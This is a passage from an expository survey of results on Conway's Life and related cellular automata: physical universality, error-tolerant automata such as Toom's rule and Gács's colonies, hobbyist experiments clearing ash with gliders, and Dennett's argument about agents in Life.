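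No known defence in Life guarantees that a blinker will run forever. A glider can cross any finite margin of dead cells around the blinker, and Salo and Törmä's ring keeps out influence only as long as nothing destroys it. Janzing and Wocjan raise the possibility that no preparation of a finite region can provide this guarantee, but they don't prove it. No published theorem appears to settle the question.

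One obstacle to such a proof is that uncertainty is hard to contain in Life. Schaeffer tracks an unknown region by marking as unknown every cell whose state might depend on it. In his own automaton, the unknown cells move away along diagonals. In Life, they usually disappear or spread everywhere. Schaeffer mentions two simple exceptions, a block and a blinker made of unknown cells, and says others are hard to construct.

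### Control rules out protection

Janzing proves that in a physically universal automaton, no preparation of a finite region can guarantee that a pattern lasts forever. Suppose some preparation of a finite region ensured that part of it, $R$, contained the pattern $c_f$ at every time from $t_0$ onwards, whatever lay outside. Take a second region of the same shape, more than $t_0$ cells away, and consider the transformation that swaps the contents of the two regions. By physical universality, some arrangement of the remaining cells carries out this swap. Information moves at most one cell per step, so the swap can't finish before $t_0$. When it finishes, $R$ contains whatever was in the corresponding part of the second region, which need not be $c_f$, contradicting the assumption.

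No agent in such a world could be permanently safe. Janzing and Wocjan show that if the surroundings are random and every arrangement has some chance of occurring, any finite pattern has a non-zero probability of turning into any other pattern of the same shape at some time. An agent could become an empty region or an agent with the opposite goal. The probability may be tiny, so the theorem doesn't imply that agents would die quickly.

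The result of controlling a region may not last. Janzing's definitions require it only at one time $t$, and in Schaeffer's automaton the new contents scatter just as the old ones did. But the designer can arrange for the region to be repaired repeatedly. Janzing and Wocjan prove that a physically universal automaton can carry out any finite sequence of transformations, because the output of one machine can include the next machine, ready to run.

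Janzing and Wocjan measure the resources needed for these repairs by the number of cells the designer has to set. In Schaeffer's automaton, restoring one bit $n$ times takes at least $n/4 - 1$ cells, counting each two-by-two block as one cell. Restoring it a million times therefore takes at least 249,999 cells. This is because everything the designer places eventually flies away, and each starting position can account for the bit's presence at most once. It is an open question whether another physically universal automaton could protect information with fewer cells.

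In Life with bricks, by contrast, a blinker behind bricks needs no repairs, but no outside machine can read or change it. An agent enclosed in the same way would be safe but unable to sense or act.

### The unknown region is on the wrong side

Unlike Turing universality, physical universality guarantees something about cells that the designer has not arranged. But in its definition, the unknown cells form a bounded region and the designer sets everything around them, whereas an embedded agent is itself the bounded region.

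| | The designer sets | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Turing universality | the pattern and its surroundings | nothing |
| Physical universality | all the surroundings | a finite region |
| An embedded agent that copes | a finite pattern | most of the surroundings |

In Schaeffer's ten-by-ten example, the process takes 50,000 steps, so anything within 50,000 cells of the square could interfere. To guarantee the result whatever lies further out, the designer would generally have to set about ten billion cells to control 100. Aaronson describes the construction as "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise", so setting those cells approximately would not be enough.

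Janzing and Wocjan draw a related distinction between a finite configuration and finite resources. A Turing machine in Life may start with finitely many live cells, but if it relies on all the other cells being dead, someone must have set infinitely many cells. With finite resources, all but finitely many cells would be unknown, as they are for an embedded agent.

An agent would face the same problem on a larger scale if it treated a nearby object as the unknown region and built a machine around it. The machine would need clean space on every side of the object and further out, so the agent would first have to clear that space of unknown contents.

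### Controllers specified only roughly

All these constructions also require the designer to set the state of each cell exactly. People can move single atoms with hand-operated instruments, even though their hands are far less precise than the result. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, asks whether an automaton could allow similar control if the designer only divided the surroundings into large blocks and specified the density of each cell state in each block, within some tolerance.

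Janzing shows that this is impossible. Suppose such a controller flips one cell and leaves the cell to its right unchanged. Moving the whole controller one cell to the right changes each density in a 10,000-by-10,000-cell block by at most one part in 10,000. If the original densities were well within the tolerance, the moved controller still meets the specification, so it must leave the right-hand cell unchanged. But the automaton has the same rule everywhere, so the moved controller must do what the original did, one cell further to the right. It therefore flips the right-hand cell, which is a contradiction. The argument applies to every cellular automaton, including Life.

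Janzing accepts that it would be more reasonable to have the controller act on a cell at a certain position relative to itself, but he doubts that a roughly specified controller has a position that is exact to one cell. If some of its blocks move by one cell, others stay put and the rest change shape slightly to fill the gaps, it is unclear whether the controller has moved. He doesn't conclude that precise control is impossible, since people eventually got from hand axes to ion traps by using crude tools to make more precise ones. How precision could increase in this way in an automaton is an open problem.

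## Theorems on computing when cells make errors

A machine in Life can fail because it meets an object its designer didn't plan for, even though every cell obeys the rule. If cells sometimes took the wrong state, a machine could also fail with nothing else nearby. Cells in Conway's Life never make such errors, but mathematicians have proved a good deal about automata whose cells do, including what a structure needs to survive constant errors.

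In the simplest model, each cell takes the wrong state at each update with a small probability $p$, independently of the others. An error changes the cell's state but not its rule, so the cell can update correctly the next time.

### How long a machine lasts without repair

Suppose a machine needs all of its $N$ cells to update correctly for $T$ generations. The chance of this is

$$(1-p)^{NT} \approx e^{-pNT}.$$

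*OTCA metapixel* lists 64,691 live cells for the metapixel, which takes 35,328 generations to simulate one step. If only those cells must update correctly, one step needs about 2.29 billion correct updates. With one error per billion updates, the metapixel has about a 10% chance of completing one step and a 1% chance of completing two. For a 99% chance of completing one step, the error rate must be below about 4.4 errors per trillion updates.

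Counting only the live cells is a large simplification, because their number changes during the cycle, some errors do no harm, and errors in dead cells can destroy a pattern. In *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) count 28 single-cell errors that change a block into something else, and all 28 are wrong births in the dead cells around it. If one of the block's four live cells dies by mistake, the other three restore it in the next generation. But a wrong birth against one of the block's sides makes the whole block vanish within four generations.

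At the other extreme, we could require all 4,194,304 cells in the metapixel's square to update correctly. The error rate would then have to be below about 7 in 100 trillion. This is too strict, because a single cell born by mistake in open space dies on the next step.

Every part of the machine has to correct errors all the time. Running two computers side by side and comparing their results from time to time isn't enough because, as Gács points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, errors will probably hit both of them between comparisons.

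### Toom's rule

The mathematician Andrei Toom found a two-dimensional rule that does this. Each cell is 0 or 1, and at each step it takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours.

Suppose every cell should be 0, but a three-by-three square has been set to 1. The northeast corner cell has 0s to its north and east, so it changes back to 0. The two cells next to it then also have 0s to their north and east, so they change back in the second step. The square is gone after five steps, which correct 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 cells in turn.

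The same thing happens to any finite island of wrong cells. The island fits inside a right-angled triangle whose long side faces northeast. Each cell on the long side has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it becomes correct. A cell outside the triangle has at most one wrong vote out of three, so it stays correct. The long side therefore moves inwards by one cell per step until no wrong cells are left. The rule treats 0 and 1 alike, so it also removes islands of 0s from a grid of 1s.

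The lopsided choice of neighbours is essential. If each cell takes the majority of itself and all four side neighbours, a square of wrong cells never shrinks on its own, because even a corner cell has two wrong neighbours and its own wrong value. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, explains that random errors can wear such a square away if they favour neither value. If they favour the wrong value, a large island of wrong cells grows. Under Toom's rule, islands shrink at a constant speed, and a low rate of new errors slows the shrinking but does not stop it, even when all the errors push cells toward the same value.

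Toom proved that if $p$ is small enough and every cell in an infinite grid starts with the same value, then at any later time each cell has only a small chance of having a different value. Simulations suggest that the rule tolerates errors in about 5% of updates, but proofs guarantee much less. The best bound in *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) is 2.8 errors per million updates. A finite grid with errors always loses all information about its starting state eventually, but under Toom's rule the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the grid.

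*Squeezing codes* (2025) calls Toom's rule the first example of a robust memory. But the rule uses the entire grid to store one bit, and an agent could not last under it, because it removes finite patterns of 1s on a background of 0s, whether they are errors or carefully designed machines.

### A computer protected by voting

In 1988 Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to build a reliable computer in three dimensions. They started with a one-dimensional automaton that can carry out any computation, and replaced each of its cells with a plane of copies. At each step, the copies in each plane first vote by Toom's rule. Then each line of cells running through the planes applies the rule of the original automaton. The voting removes errors before they build up, so the computation continues.

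Only a computation that never ends needs an infinite plane of copies. If the computation uses $S$ cells for $T$ steps, the number of copies per cell needs to grow only as $\log^2(ST)$, so squaring $ST$ quadruples the number of copies.

Correcting an error is irreversible, so it releases heat. In a solid three-dimensional machine, the heat from the inner cells must escape. Gács concludes that nobody could build such a machine to arbitrary size in physical space.

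### Colonies that simulate more reliable cells

Voting does not work in one dimension. In a row of cells, an island of errors has only two ends, and the states of the cells near an end don't show which side is wrong. Random errors make the ends wander, and new islands appear before the old ones disappear. For years experts suspected that every one-dimensional automaton with errors must eventually lose all information about its starting state. Gács disproved this in 1986, building on an outline by Georgii Kurdyumov.

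He grouped the cells into *colonies*. A colony is a row of $Q$ cells that together represent one cell of a second, simulated automaton. Each cell stores its address in the colony, from 0 to $Q-1$, and a share of the simulated cell's state. In one of Gács's simpler examples, a cell has 12 bits and a colony has 31 cells. Five bits of each cell hold its address, and one bit in each of the first 12 cells holds one bit of the simulated cell. To simulate a step, the colony fetches the corresponding 12 bits from each of the two neighbouring colonies, computes the new state and stores it.

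That example only performs a simulation, but in the full construction the colony also uses its collective information to correct its own cells. If errors destroy a colony's structure, its remains clear themselves away and the neighbouring colonies rebuild it.

A burst of errors may still destroy the information in a whole colony, but at the next level up this is an error in just one simulated cell. The simulated cells form colonies of their own, which correct such errors and simulate a third automaton, and so on without end. Each level corrects errors that are too large for the level below, and these larger errors are much rarer.

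Serious damage to a colony requires at least two separate errors close together in space and time. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ at one level, the rate at the next is therefore about $C\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is a large number because a colony has many places where two errors could coincide. Suppose $C$ is a million. An error rate of $10^{-12}$ then falls to $10^{-18}$ one level up and $10^{-30}$ two levels up. But a rate of $10^{-5}$ rises to $10^{-4}$ and then to $10^{-2}$, so the hierarchy helps only if the cells are reliable enough.

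All of this structure, including the addresses, consists of cell states, so errors can damage any of it. Gács describes much of the problem as recovering from "a mess of arbitrary size and content". His automaton can therefore also recover from some disturbances of the other kind, since an unplanned object inside it is another such mess. However, the repair depends on intact colonies around the mess, and an agent in Life has no such colonies around it.

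Gács's automaton is complex, and even a simplified version by Lawrence Gray needs 293 bits per cell. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) implemented part of Gray's version in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*. They left out the simulated levels and tested only whether cells could restore their addresses and clocks by voting. The row of cells recovered after 500 steps in which errors hit half the cells at each step, but not when the rate was 60% or more. In some of the runs at 60%, the addresses ended up in the right order but shifted along the row. The test measured recovery after the errors had stopped, and the row wasn't carrying out a computation. Gács's theorem covers only error rates that are small enough, although the paper describes his automaton as stable against any amount of noise.

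### Why metacells don't become more reliable

A metapixel made of metapixels is also a hierarchy of simulated cells, but each level is less reliable than the one below. A metapixel can't repair itself, so a simulated cell can fail if any real cell it depends on fails. The table compares the two hierarchies for an error rate of $10^{-12}$, using the simplified formulas above.

| | One level up | Two levels up |
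|---|---|---|
| Gács's colonies, with $C$ = one million | error rate $10^{-18}$ | error rate $10^{-30}$ |
| Metapixels, counting live cells only | 0.23% chance of failure per step | about 5 million errors per step, so failure is almost certain |

Since Life is intrinsically universal, metacells could simulate Gács's automaton or the three-dimensional computer. (A two-dimensional grid can simulate a finite three-dimensional machine.) But this wouldn't show that Life can compute reliably despite errors, because the errors would hit the metacells, and the theorems about Gács's automaton assume that a cell hit by an error still follows its rule afterwards. An error that destroys an eater in a metapixel's rule columns changes the simulated cell's rule permanently, just as a stray glider can, because the simulated colonies could correct a cell's *state* but couldn't replace the eater.

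A metacell that repaired its own parts might avoid this difficulty, but nobody appears to have designed one. It would have to detect damage and use gliders to rebuild the damaged parts, while errors were also hitting the gliders and the repair equipment.

### What noise does to universality in general

Some results suggest that noise destroys universality. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) studies systems whose state is a point in a bounded, finite-dimensional region. Without noise, even a point moving along a line segment can simulate a Turing machine, using the infinitely many digits of its position as the tape. Noise makes all but the first few digits meaningless. Braverman and colleagues prove that for almost every noise level, a computer can calculate the system's long-term statistics, which may be impossible without the noise.

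Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, propose a more general limit. They define a system's memory as the largest amount of information it can carry from one moment to the next, and suggest that this bounds what the system can compute, however long it runs. For a point on a segment of length 1 with noise of size $\varepsilon$, the memory is roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, so noise of one part in a million leaves about 20 bits. Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2015), in *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the memory needed to predict the long-term statistics of such systems.

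These results don't rule out a reliable computer in Life, because an infinite grid has unlimited storage. The 2012 paper explicitly excludes such systems from its conjecture about noise. The 2019 paper extends part of the theory to infinitely many dimensions, but the noise there disturbs the state of the system as a whole. This doesn't contradict Gács's work on automata, where errors hit each cell separately. The limit on memory does matter for an agent that occupies a fixed, finite region.

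### Life with missed updates

In a milder kind of error, a cell sometimes misses an update and keeps its old state. Fatès and Morvan, in *Perturbing the Topology of the Game of Life Increases its Robustness*, studied this on a 50 by 50 grid with opposite edges joined. Each cell applied Life's rule with probability $\alpha$ at each step. Blok and Bergersen had earlier found that the behavior changes at $\alpha \approx 0.91$. Above this value, random starting patterns settle into sparse ash as usual, while below it, live cells gradually fill the grid with a dense labyrinth.

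A labyrinth can grow from a few live cells. At $\alpha = 0.5$, Fatès and Morvan placed each possible three-by-three pattern on an empty grid and ran it 1,000 times. Patterns with fewer than three live cells always died out. With three live cells, about 1.3% of runs produced a labyrinth, and with all nine cells live, 41% did. Under these conditions, a small piece of debris could grow until it engulfed any machine on the grid.

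However, machines would fail long before $\alpha$ fell to 0.91. Memory made of blocks would survive missed updates, because blocks are still lifes, whose cells keep the same state under the rule anyway. But the gliders that read and write this memory each need four cells to change in every generation, two births and two deaths. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the chance that all of a glider's changes happen on time for 100 generations is $0.99^{400}$, or about 1.8%.

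Some automata can still compute when cells miss updates. Gács notes that there is a simple way to carry out arbitrary computations when cells update at different times but make no other errors, and his one-dimensional automaton tolerates both uneven timing and other errors. These methods rely on choosing a suitable rule, whereas an agent in Life has to use Life's.

### Life with random errors

Vidunas and Vaicekauskas consider errors that flip cells between live and dead, but so rarely that a pattern always settles before the next one. They ask what each pattern becomes after an error. The number of single-cell errors that change a common pattern ranges from 25 for the blinker to 52 for the pond. At one error per million updates, a block would last about 36,000 generations on average and a pond about 19,000.

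They also looked for *immortal* sets of patterns, in which any single error leads back to a pattern in the set. An agent could survive isolated errors this way even if its form kept changing. Starting from a block on grids of up to 10 by 10 cells with opposite edges joined, they found no immortal set except the empty grid. Whether one exists on the infinite grid is an open question. Even an immortal set would not be enough for reliable computing at a fixed error rate, because two errors would sometimes occur close together and the definition covers only one at a time.

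In simulations from *Thermodynamics in Stochastic Conway Game of Life* (2023), the average lifetime of a population of live cells begins to rise once random errors become frequent enough, because the errors keep producing new live cells. But a population's survival doesn't mean that any particular pattern survives, let alone a memory or a computation.

Errors also create objects in empty space. Three wrong births side by side in the same generation make a blinker, and the chance of this at any given place is about $p^3$ per generation. If $p$ is one in a million, that chance is only one in $10^{18}$, but on an infinite grid it still happens somewhere in every generation. A machine in noisy Life would therefore have to deal with stray objects as well as errors in its own cells, even if the grid around it started empty.

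No one appears to have published a proof that a reliable computer is possible in noisy Life, or a proof that it is impossible. Toom's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires that changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 never turns a cell from 1 to 0, and in Life an extra live neighbour can kill a cell. Kurdyumov also showed that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton with random updates, whether it eventually forgets its starting state. Simulations at a few error rates could mislead, because an automaton can switch between forgetting and remembering more than once as the error rate rises. *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026) cites a one-dimensional automaton, due to Marsan, Sablik and Törmä, that switches twice.

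## Experiments with damage and debris

If every cell follows the rule without error, a correctly designed machine in Life can fail only when something from outside reaches it. A few researchers have worked out exactly what contact does to very small patterns, and hobbyists have fired gliders into ash to test whether a machine could clear space for itself. Nobody seems to have tested how long a complete computer lasts in debris, so the evidence is about parts of machines.

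### Switching off one cell

Life enthusiasts generally expect a computer to stop working if someone switches off almost any of its live cells. No published test seems to have gone through a whole computer cell by cell, but its parts are small enough to check. The expectation is wrong for blocks, which restore a single lost cell. Gliders are much more fragile. Here is one form of the glider, moving down and to the right:

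```
. O .
. . O
O O O
```

Working through the rule by hand for each deletion gives the following results.

| Cell switched off | What is left |
|---|---|
| top | a beehive |
| middle row | four blinkers |
| bottom left | a block |
| bottom middle | nothing |
| bottom right | nothing |

All five deletions destroy the glider. Two leave the space empty, so a 1 in the message becomes a 0. The other three also leave a new object in the lane for the next glider to hit. Gliders made up about two thirds of the live cells at the end of Rendell's 2011 run, so deleting a random live cell would probably have destroyed one. Whether the computation would have failed depends on whether a later step needed that glider.

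### Disturbances that a glider survives

Randall Beer studies how a glider's surroundings can affect it in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. He treats the glider as a minimal example of *autopoiesis*, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for systems that continually produce themselves. He divides the possible disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those that don't, and uses its reactions to the second kind to map what he calls its cognitive domain.

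One extra live cell illustrates the division. If the cell is two squares to the right of the bottom row in the drawing above, with one dead cell in between, two more cells come alive beside the glider, and after four generations the whole grid is empty. If the extra cell is instead two squares below that position, directly in the glider's path, it dies immediately for lack of neighbours and the glider carries on as before.

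Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, a preprint without peer review, give a notation for this. If $S_x$ is a pattern's present state and $S_y$ its next one, they group together all the surroundings $e$ that lead from one to the other:

$$E_{xy} = \{\, e : (S_x, e) \to S_y \,\}$$

Empty surroundings and surroundings with the harmless extra cell belong to the same group for the glider above. The glider reacts to both in the same way, so its later behaviour cannot depend on which it met.

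A block is small enough that every arrangement of the cells around it can be checked. Twelve cells touch it, so there are 4,096 possible arrangements of live and dead cells. Each of the block's cells already has three live neighbours, so one more kills it. All four therefore survive the next generation only when all twelve surrounding cells are dead. In 3,649 of the arrangements, all four die at once. The damage isn't always permanent, because some collisions end with the block back in its original shape.

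Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands want to measure agency by how far a system, compared with its environment, determines its own next state. They don't think influencing the environment is enough, because wind also influences the rock it erodes. This is useful in Life, where an exploding piece of debris can change a large area without being an agent. But a measure based on the next state covers only one generation, and a pattern that survives one generation of contact may still fall apart in the second.

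In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) follows the interaction for longer. For sufficiently small grids, he works out every way in which a glider and its environment can affect each other, and from this he derives all the possible "lives" of a glider. This complete list is an advantage over trying a few collisions, but the method can't be extended to much larger grids because the number of possible states grows too quickly. A grid of 5 by 5 cells has about 34 million, and one of 10 by 10 has about $10^{30}$. A glider also has no memory in which to store an agent program, so even a full account of its survival is little evidence about whether a computer could survive.

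### A small designed region in a large random one

Suppose a designer controls a corner of $10^{20}$ by $10^{20}$ cells in a grid of $10^{30}$ by $10^{30}$, and all other cells start in random states. Could the designer set up the corner so that, for at least 99% of the random settings, the whole grid resembles a chosen picture, such as a smiley face, after $10^{60}$ generations?

A rough calculation suggests that the random region is unlikely to contain a rival machine that would draw a different picture. If a coin toss decides each cell, a particular arrangement of $n$ cells should appear about $A/2^n$ times in an area of $A$ cells. The region should therefore contain at least one copy of any given arrangement of up to about $\log_2 A$ cells. For $10^{60}$ cells this is about 199 cells, or a square of 14 by 14. Even an area of $10^{120}$ cells would only raise the figure to about 398. By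 comparison, Gotts's recipe for building one switch engine uses 53 gliders, which would fill 477 cells if packed into three-by-three squares without gaps.

This calculation applies to the random cells at the start, and something more complex could conceivably develop later. But random regions of Life normally settle into ash, so the designer's machine would mostly run into blocks, blinkers and beehives. It would have to remove them before it could build anything.

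### Clearing debris without looking at it

Callahan (1994), in *Louis Howell's question of block clearing in life (simple solution)*, showed how to clear a sparse field of blocks whose positions are unknown. A machine fires groups of three gliders along the edge of the field, and each group destroys the first block it meets on the outermost diagonal. If no diagonal touches more than $k$ blocks, the machine can clear each diagonal by firing $k$ groups before moving on to the next. A field 100 diagonals wide with at most five blocks on each would take 500 groups, or 1,500 gliders. Surplus groups do no harm because they pass through cleared space.

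The method needs an empty lane to start from, and the blocks must be far enough apart that a collision with one doesn't disturb the others. Howell pointed out that in a random field some objects will be close together however sparse the field is. Callahan agreed, and added that such sparse fields are unrealistic, since even small starting patterns produce much denser debris.

A more general method would reduce the number of possibilities step by step. Suppose an unknown object could be any of 50 things, and the machine fires the same salvo whichever it is. Each of the 50 has exactly one outcome, and some outcomes may coincide, so the number of possibilities can fall but never rise. With the right series of salvos, empty space might be the only possibility left. Life destroys information, which helps here but also prevents it from being physically universal. Callahan doubted that the method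 could handle dense debris, because the collisions spread and hit other unknown objects.

Callahan also tried tunnelling through ordinary debris with a steady stream of gliders. This worked for a while, until a collision caused a larger explosion. Later gliders fed the explosion, which spread back along the tunnel. Streams with a glider every 30 generations always seemed to back up to their source. He suggested pausing the stream after an explosion to let the debris settle.

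Later trials support his suggestion. In *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on the ConwayLife forum, a contributor called itaibn filled a diagonal strip about 10,000 cells long with random cells, let it settle for 20,000 generations, and fired gliders into the ash at regular intervals. The path tended to get longer with a glider every 200 or 1,000 generations, in some runs reaching 10,000 cells, but not with a glider every 30 or 100. Another contributor had recommended odd intervals, because slow streams with even intervals often produce *crystals*, regular growths that creep back towards the source. In the trials, however, odd intervals did worse. Crystals formed at even intervals, but other debris usually broke them up.

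Clearing a path this way is slow. itaibn sent one glider every 200 generations and needed about 20 gliders to extend the path by one diagonal cell, or about 4,000 generations per cell. A glider in empty space travels the same distance in four generations. The results varied widely between runs, and itaibn did no statistical tests.

The script that itaibn published erased everything in a small rectangle at the gliders' source before placing each new glider there, an advantage that a machine made of Life cells would not have. In an earlier trial by hand, debris reached the source twice before the gliders escaped, and it would probably have wrecked a real gun. So the trials are evidence that gliders can cut a path through settled ash, but not that a machine could survive while doing it.

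### Paths wide enough to build in

A path for a single lane of gliders is too narrow for most construction. itaibn first reported that alternating between two neighbouring lanes, with 1,000 gliders in each, widened the path, but withdrew the claim after further trials in January 2015. In a later hobbyist trial, gliders were fired slowly along twenty adjacent lanes in the hope that each collision would destroy more ash than it created, but ash piled up.

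Some objects also stop a stream completely. At first, itaibn estimated from the frequency of eaters in ordinary ash that a path could reach 2.6 million cells before an eater blocked it. This was far too optimistic, because a collision between two gliders can make an eater, so the clearing process creates some of its own obstacles. Several objects more common than eaters can also absorb gliders in pairs. One of them, an oscillator called the beacon, can absorb any stream of evenly spaced gliders, though irregular streams should be able to destroy it.

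The technique has improved since then. Greene, the builder of the 2013 propagator, reported that experiments up to October 2021 had made a workable "space-cleaning" mechanism look much more likely than it had a year earlier. He didn't consider it proved, and he expected that it would always fail on some arrangements of ash. But he thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow machine to draw the smiley face more than 99% of the time.

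The search was still going on in the summer of 2026, when a post in the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas* mentioned someone looking for ash-clearing salvos made of the fast spaceships that travel along rows and columns. That person had just found a reaction in which a block absorbs two of these spaceships and survives, whereas a clearing salvo needs to remove the block. Other hobbyists used the reaction to build a series of oscillators. No finished clearing machine seems to have appeared by then.

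The grid contains about $10^{56}$ patches of 100 by 100 cells. If a single failure ended the attempt, a 99% success rate for the whole grid would require the machine to fail on no more than about one patch in $10^{58}$, a rate too low for any trial to measure. Any realistic design therefore has to recover from failures.

One proposal is to use a population of self-copying machines, each of which clears some space and builds a copy there. According to a contributor to *Life inside the game of life*, the population would grow if the machines failed less than half the time. This is right if each success adds one machine and each failure destroys one. With a success rate of 60%, a population that starts with one machine has a two-in-three chance of dying out, but starting with ten reduces this to less than 2%. These figures assume that the machines fail independently, whereas in Life one explosion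 could destroy several neighbours. Leaving ash between the machines might stop explosions from spreading.

Even if this worked, only the population would survive, not any particular machine. To outlast its first body, an agent would have to pass on its memory as well as its design, and the new body would have to keep that memory intact.

Another contributor to the thread objected that living things reproduce in varied surroundings and exploit the structures they find there, whereas these machines would first clear the debris away. An agent that has to empty its surroundings before it can do anything copes with debris only in a limited sense.

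### Probing with gliders

An agent also needs to find out what is around it. One simple method is to fire a glider along a path and wait for one to come back, which itaibn calls *pinging*. A glider takes four generations to move one cell diagonally, so an echo from $d$ cells away returns after about $8d$ generations, plus the time the collision takes. An echo after about 3,680 generations would mean the path was roughly 460 cells long.

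Usually there is no echo. The trial by hand cleared about 460 cells and produced only two echoes. It also produced near misses, in which a glider came back slightly off the lane and left debris in the part of the path that was already clear.

If nothing comes back from a probe, the reason is hard to determine. The lane may have been empty, the probe may have moved or destroyed a block, or an eater may have absorbed the probe. Blocks are the most common still lifes in ash, and a collision between a glider and a single block never sends out a glider. Repeating the probe helps, because if nothing comes back after many attempts, that suggests an eater or a crystal. But repetition also disturbs the debris further, and according to *New Wrinkles in the Slow-Salvo Construction Game*, a second hit on the same block can start a chain reaction.

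Moving objects are no easier to probe. The Life Lexicon, a glossary of Life terms, lists only two collisions between two gliders that produce a glider and leave no debris.

To repair what a probe has changed, the machine must infer what was there before. Suppose the lane contains either a block that the probe destroys or an eater that absorbs the probe and recovers. Neither collision sends anything back, so the machine can't tell whether it should replace a block or do nothing. A second glider would fly past where the block had been, whereas an eater would absorb it. But to notice the difference, the machine would need a detector further along the lane, in territory it hasn't explored.

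Sensing is therefore harder than clearing in an important respect, because different objects must produce different responses. Clearing works best when every object ends up as empty space, but a collision that has the same result for every object destroys the information the agent wanted.

A contributor to *Life inside the game of life* proposed a way to check whether a building site is clear. The machine sets off a small reaction next to each cell that must be empty, and the reaction returns a glider if the cell is clear. If the glider fails to arrive, the machine resumes clearing and then restarts all the checks. The contributor doubted the proposal, because random ash might cause one explosion after another and the machine might never finish. An adversary could also arrange objects that return a false "all clear" glider, and the machine would then start building in the middle of debris.

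Some objects can be detected without lasting harm. Life enthusiasts call a device that detects a passing object and leaves it as it was a *heisenburp*. *Construction Challenges and Ideas* includes one for a spaceship called the lobster. As the lobster passes, it disturbs some still lifes placed near its path, which release a glider, and the lobster continues undamaged. The device then needs 3,123 generations before it can work again. It is built for one known spaceship on one known path, whereas an agent in ash would need to recognise objects whose type and position it doesn't know.

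### How early a warning can arrive

A detector 1,000 diagonal cells from an agent might be able to warn the agent of an approaching glider in time for it to act. One objection is that information in Life travels no faster than a glider, so the warning and the glider would arrive together.

The objection is correct for signals that cross dead cells. A lightweight spaceship travels at half the speed of light, twice the speed of a glider, but only along a row or column. To reach the agent, the warning would have to travel 1,000 cells horizontally and 1,000 vertically, which takes 4,000 generations, exactly as long as the glider takes. No spaceship could make the trip faster, because a pattern moving into empty space can advance by at most one cell every two generations, counting horizontal and vertical steps together, and the glider already moves at this limit.

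Signals can travel faster along a line built in advance. Life has wires, which are long repeating patterns that carry a disturbance from one end to the other. One of them carries signals diagonally at five ninths of the speed of light.

| How the warning travels | Generations needed for 1,000 diagonal cells | Head start over the glider |
|---|---|---|
| glider | 4,000 | none |
| spaceships along a row and then a column | 4,000 | none |
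| wire at five ninths of the speed of light | 1,800 | 2,200 |

These figures exclude the time needed to detect the glider and convert the signal at each end, but 2,200 generations could still be long enough for a response. A construction arm that fires a glider every 90 generations could send about 24 gliders in that time, although they would also have to travel to the building site. As few as two gliders can make an eater in open space. If the agent knew the incoming glider's exact lane and timing, it might be able to put an eater in its path.

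The objection therefore holds except where the agent has already laid a wire. To lay the wire, the agent must first clear a strip of ash 1,000 cells long and keep it clear. A stray glider could also break the wire, and then no warning would arrive. To guard against this, the detector could send regular signals when all is well, so that a missing signal would be a warning. But each wire covers only one approach, and gliders can arrive from four directions on any of a huge number of lanes.

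The warning is useful against the detected glider only if the detector lets it pass. A detector that absorbs the glider removes the danger itself, so its warning helps only with later gliders.

### Walls, shields and gates

An agent that can't react to each glider might rely on a permanent defence. Ordinary eaters absorb gliders only on particular lanes. An object called eater 2 covers four adjacent lanes, and another, the highway robber, absorbs gliders on a lane at its edge without affecting those on the next lane out. A staggered row of highway robbers could therefore form a wall against gliders from one direction. The wall would fail if two gliders arrived too close together on the same lane, and it is designed to stop only gliders.

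A cruder shield is a field of widely spaced blocks. Since a glider that hits a single block never releases another glider, the field should absorb at least a few stray gliders. But most of these collisions move or destroy the block, so the shield wears away. *Life inside the game of life* raises but does not answer the question of which spacing would last longest.

A better wall would repair itself. Enthusiasts have discussed a design in which a glider that hits the wall makes it collapse in a predictable way, and the collapse triggers machinery inside that builds a new wall. The debris would have to be the same wherever the glider hit, or the machinery would build on top of unknown objects. Repairs would also be slow, and a second glider might get through even if it arrived a million generations after the first. Nobody appears to have built such a wall. It is also an open problem whether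 there is a pattern that can recover from a change to any single cell in or beside it.

These defences matter most at the start of the smiley-face problem, before the random cells have settled. The border between the designed corner and the random region is $2 \times 10^{20}$ cells long. If only one glider entered for every million cells of border, the corner would receive 200 trillion gliders. The trials on clearing ash began after everything had settled, so they did not cover this stage.

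Another proposal is to do the same inside the grid: keep the machine behind a wall until the region outside has turned into ash, then open gates to let clearing machines out. Salo and Törmä's ring can't serve as the wall, because once the agent opened a gate in it, nothing could close that gate again.

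## Arguments from universality to agency

Philosophers and AI researchers have drawn conclusions about minds and agents from the fact that Life can support a computer, although nobody has yet built a Life machine that can maintain itself in ash, the debris left after a random pattern settles. Some of these conclusions require only a computer on an otherwise empty grid, while others require a pattern that could take over a randomly filled one.

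### A chess player made of cells

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses Life to argue that beliefs and goals can be real even in a world where one simple rule determines everything. He describes three ways of predicting what a pattern will do. In the *physical stance*, an observer applies the rule to every cell, which is laborious but never wrong. In the *design stance*, the observer treats gliders and eaters as lasting objects with known behaviour. This is much quicker, but the predictions hold only if nothing interferes with those objects. In the *intentional stance*, the observer asks what the pattern is trying to achieve and what information it has, and expects it to act accordingly.

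Dennett imagines a universal Turing machine in Life that plays chess against itself. An observer who knows how its gliders encode moves can ignore the cells, work out White's best move and predict the gliders that will represent it. Dennett compares this with tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. The observer would actually save far more computation than that, because Rendell's 2011 machine needs 23,040 generations for each step. At that rate, 300,000 generations would cover only 13 steps, vastly fewer than a Turing machine needs to choose a chess move.

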